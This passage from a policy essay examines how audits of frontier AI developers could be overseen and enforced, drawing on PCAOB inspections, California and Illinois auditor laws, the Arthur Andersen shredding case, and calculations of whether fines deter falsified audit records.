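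EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the results, calculating that the earlier trend would have produced a Big Four rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, rather than 8%. During the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so the board may have removed some before publication. The article describes this as speculation, and outsiders can't check because the drafts are confidential. An inspection body for AI audits could avoid this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why.

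The PCAOB's inspectors are also limited by having no direct access to the company's own books. They see what the auditor kept and what the company published, so they can discover that an auditor did too little work, but they could miss a false file that is complete and consistent.

Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the PCAOB now plans to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control. This may make sense for large accounting firms with decades of established procedure, but it would be a poor model for AI, where many auditors are small and new, and their files are the best evidence of what they did.

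### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of those who broke the rules. In serious cases it could fine them or refer them for prosecution. The government would approve its standards. As a private organisation, it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

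Brundage and colleagues also suggest that it develop ways to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would go further than an ordinary PCAOB inspection, because the second auditor could compare the first auditor's file with the developer's own records. The developer would have to agree to the second audit in the original contract unless a law required it.

The draft Great American AI Act would give some of these jobs to a federal centre. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the centre would license auditors and review audit results, and could suspend or discipline auditors that broke the rules. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would override some state laws on AI audits, but MLex (2026) reported in September that the bill had not advanced.

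### Registration, standards and the shortage of auditors

California will have a registry of AI auditors before anyone has agreed on how to judge their work. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, raised this objection at a July 2025 hearing on AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "will breed distrust", according to an AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). A customer might assume that a registered auditor is a good one, then lose faith in all registered auditors after a bad audit.

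The Chamber is right that a registry can't guarantee good work. Lawmakers partly conceded this in the enacted law, which requires a notice that registration is not an endorsement. SB 813 will add criteria for auditors who want a state credential. But the Chamber also opposed an earlier version of SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it. It doubted that the seven members of a proposed commission could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which consult thousands of experts over many years. Illinois audits begin in 2028, so waiting for such a process would leave the first auditors without a registry or standards.

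The Gujarat trial suggests that objective standards aren't enough either. Auditors there were certified, had the required degrees and worked with exact numerical limits for each pollutant, yet they still submitted false readings. Precise standards make it easier to prove that a report is false, but someone still has to repeat the measurements to do so.

Finding people to do this will be difficult. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. More than 100 of them worked for the UK's AI Security Institute. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

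If five developers each needed a team of ten, the first audits would require 50 people, and repeating a fifth of the work might require another ten. Finding 60 people is possible, but cooling-off rules would exclude some candidates, and few people know both AI and auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining accounting firms with specialist AI organisations and training university researchers to work part-time. They also propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards. Otherwise, a small nonprofit might refuse to audit the riskiest developer for fear of a lawsuit it couldn't afford.

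### What can follow when records are missing or false

A missing record may be an accident, so the first step is to prevent further losses. The auditor and the developer should stop deleting files, and the custodian should compare its copies with theirs. The auditor then works out which conclusions depended on the record. Suppose the editing history of one of the developer's 40 safety reviews shows that someone wrote it four months after the release and backdated it. The auditor can no longer say that every release had a completed review before customers got access, and should correct the report, tell everyone who received it and recheck the other 39 reviews.

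If the auditor created the false record, someone else has to repeat the affected work. Several legal consequences may follow.

| Consequence | Who may face it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of registration or state credential | Auditors in California | After breaches such as misrepresentation in a report or poor documentation |
| Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers under Illinois law | Breaches that include materially false statements about complying with their safety framework |
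| Up to five years in prison | Anyone | Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a federal matter |
| Up to 20 years in prison | Anyone | Destroying or falsifying records in order to obstruct a federal matter |
| Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Suppliers to the federal government | Knowingly using a false statement to get paid |

The federal criminal laws don't automatically cover an Illinois audit, because the report goes to state officials. They could apply if the developer gave the false report to a federal agency or was under investigation by one. The rule on payment could matter more to companies that sell AI to the government. If a false audit report helped a developer win a contract and cost the government $20 million, the developer could owe $60 million plus penalties.

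The Illinois Act sets no penalty for destroying an old audit report, so a developer whose report proves a violation might risk less under the Act by destroying the report than by keeping it. The contract can reduce this temptation by requiring the custodian to keep a second copy.

### Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best-known case of an auditor destroying records is that of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In October 2001, the SEC began asking about Enron's accounts. Andersen's Enron team in Houston then shredded large quantities of paper and deleted emails, after reminders to follow the firm's policy on keeping documents. The shredding stopped in November, after the SEC formally demanded the firm's records.

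A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the judge fined it $500,000. Clients were already leaving, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

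The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, also tightened the rules on destroying records. The law used against Andersen punished people who persuaded others to destroy documents, so prosecutors had to show who had persuaded whom. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime to destroy or falsify a record oneself in order to obstruct a federal matter, even if no investigation had started. It also made it a crime for auditors of listed companies to wilfully discard their working papers too early. That second rule doesn't cover AI audits, so an AI auditor who discards old papers when no federal matter is expected may have broken only a contract or a state rule.

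### Whether the penalties are large enough

A company that weighs costs against gains will obey a rule only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

p × F > G

Here, p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain. The largest fine under the Illinois Act is $3 million per violation. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $3 million in about half an hour.

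Suppose skipping a safety review lets a developer release a model a week early and earn an extra $10 million a day, or $70 million in all.

| Chance of having to pay | Largest gain that a $3 million fine deters | Fine needed to deter a $70 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $450,000 | $467 million |
| 30% | $900,000 | $233 million |
| 60% | $1.8 million | $117 million |
| 100% | $3 million | $70 million |

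Even if punishment were certain, it wouldn't deter this developer. If a court counted each unreviewed release as a separate violation, 12 of them could cost up to $34 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). But the developer might also have gained from each early release.

A developer is also less likely to pay a penalty than to be caught. If an auditor has a 60% chance of finding the skipped review, and the Attorney General sues in half of such cases and wins half of those suits, the developer has a 15% chance of paying. Enforcement can change with a regulator's leadership too. According to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*, the PCAOB took 84% of its 2025 enforcement actions before its chair resigned in July. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that the PCAOB has since reorganised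 its enforcement staff into five specialised units.

Lost business could deter a developer much more than the fine. With a 30% chance of exposure, the developer in the example would need to expect to lose about $230 million in profit, on top of the fine, to be deterred. That is less than 0.5% of a year's revenue for a company of OpenAI's size. Andersen's fate shows that customers can punish a company far more severely than a court can. But Andersen's business depended on being trusted, and its clients could move to four large rivals. An AI developer's customers may stay if its model is the best available, and they can't react to a violation that the developer has redacted from the report. Large customers could strengthen this deterrent by insisting on contracts that let them leave without charge if the developer falsified its audit records.

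Managers may also weigh the risks differently from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on an early release may not care much about a fine the company pays. They are more likely to care about losing their job or going to prison, so investigators need records that show who made each decision.

The same calculation applies to auditors. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients and will lose one of them by reporting honestly. A false report keeps that client, but the auditor loses all n if the report is exposed, which happens with probability p. The auditor does better by reporting honestly if p × n is greater than 1. With a 20% chance of exposure, that requires more than five clients. An auditor with only one client risks losing only the client that a false report would keep, which is another reason to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer.

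There may be too few frontier AI developers for each auditor to have more than five clients. The chance of exposure therefore has to be higher, which means repeating more of the auditors' work. Regulators may also hesitate to remove one of the few qualified auditors, and auditors will know this. California's laws allow removal but not fines, so an intermediate penalty would be useful. The regulator could bar the person responsible and let the rest of the firm continue, or make the firm pay another auditor to repeat its last three audits.
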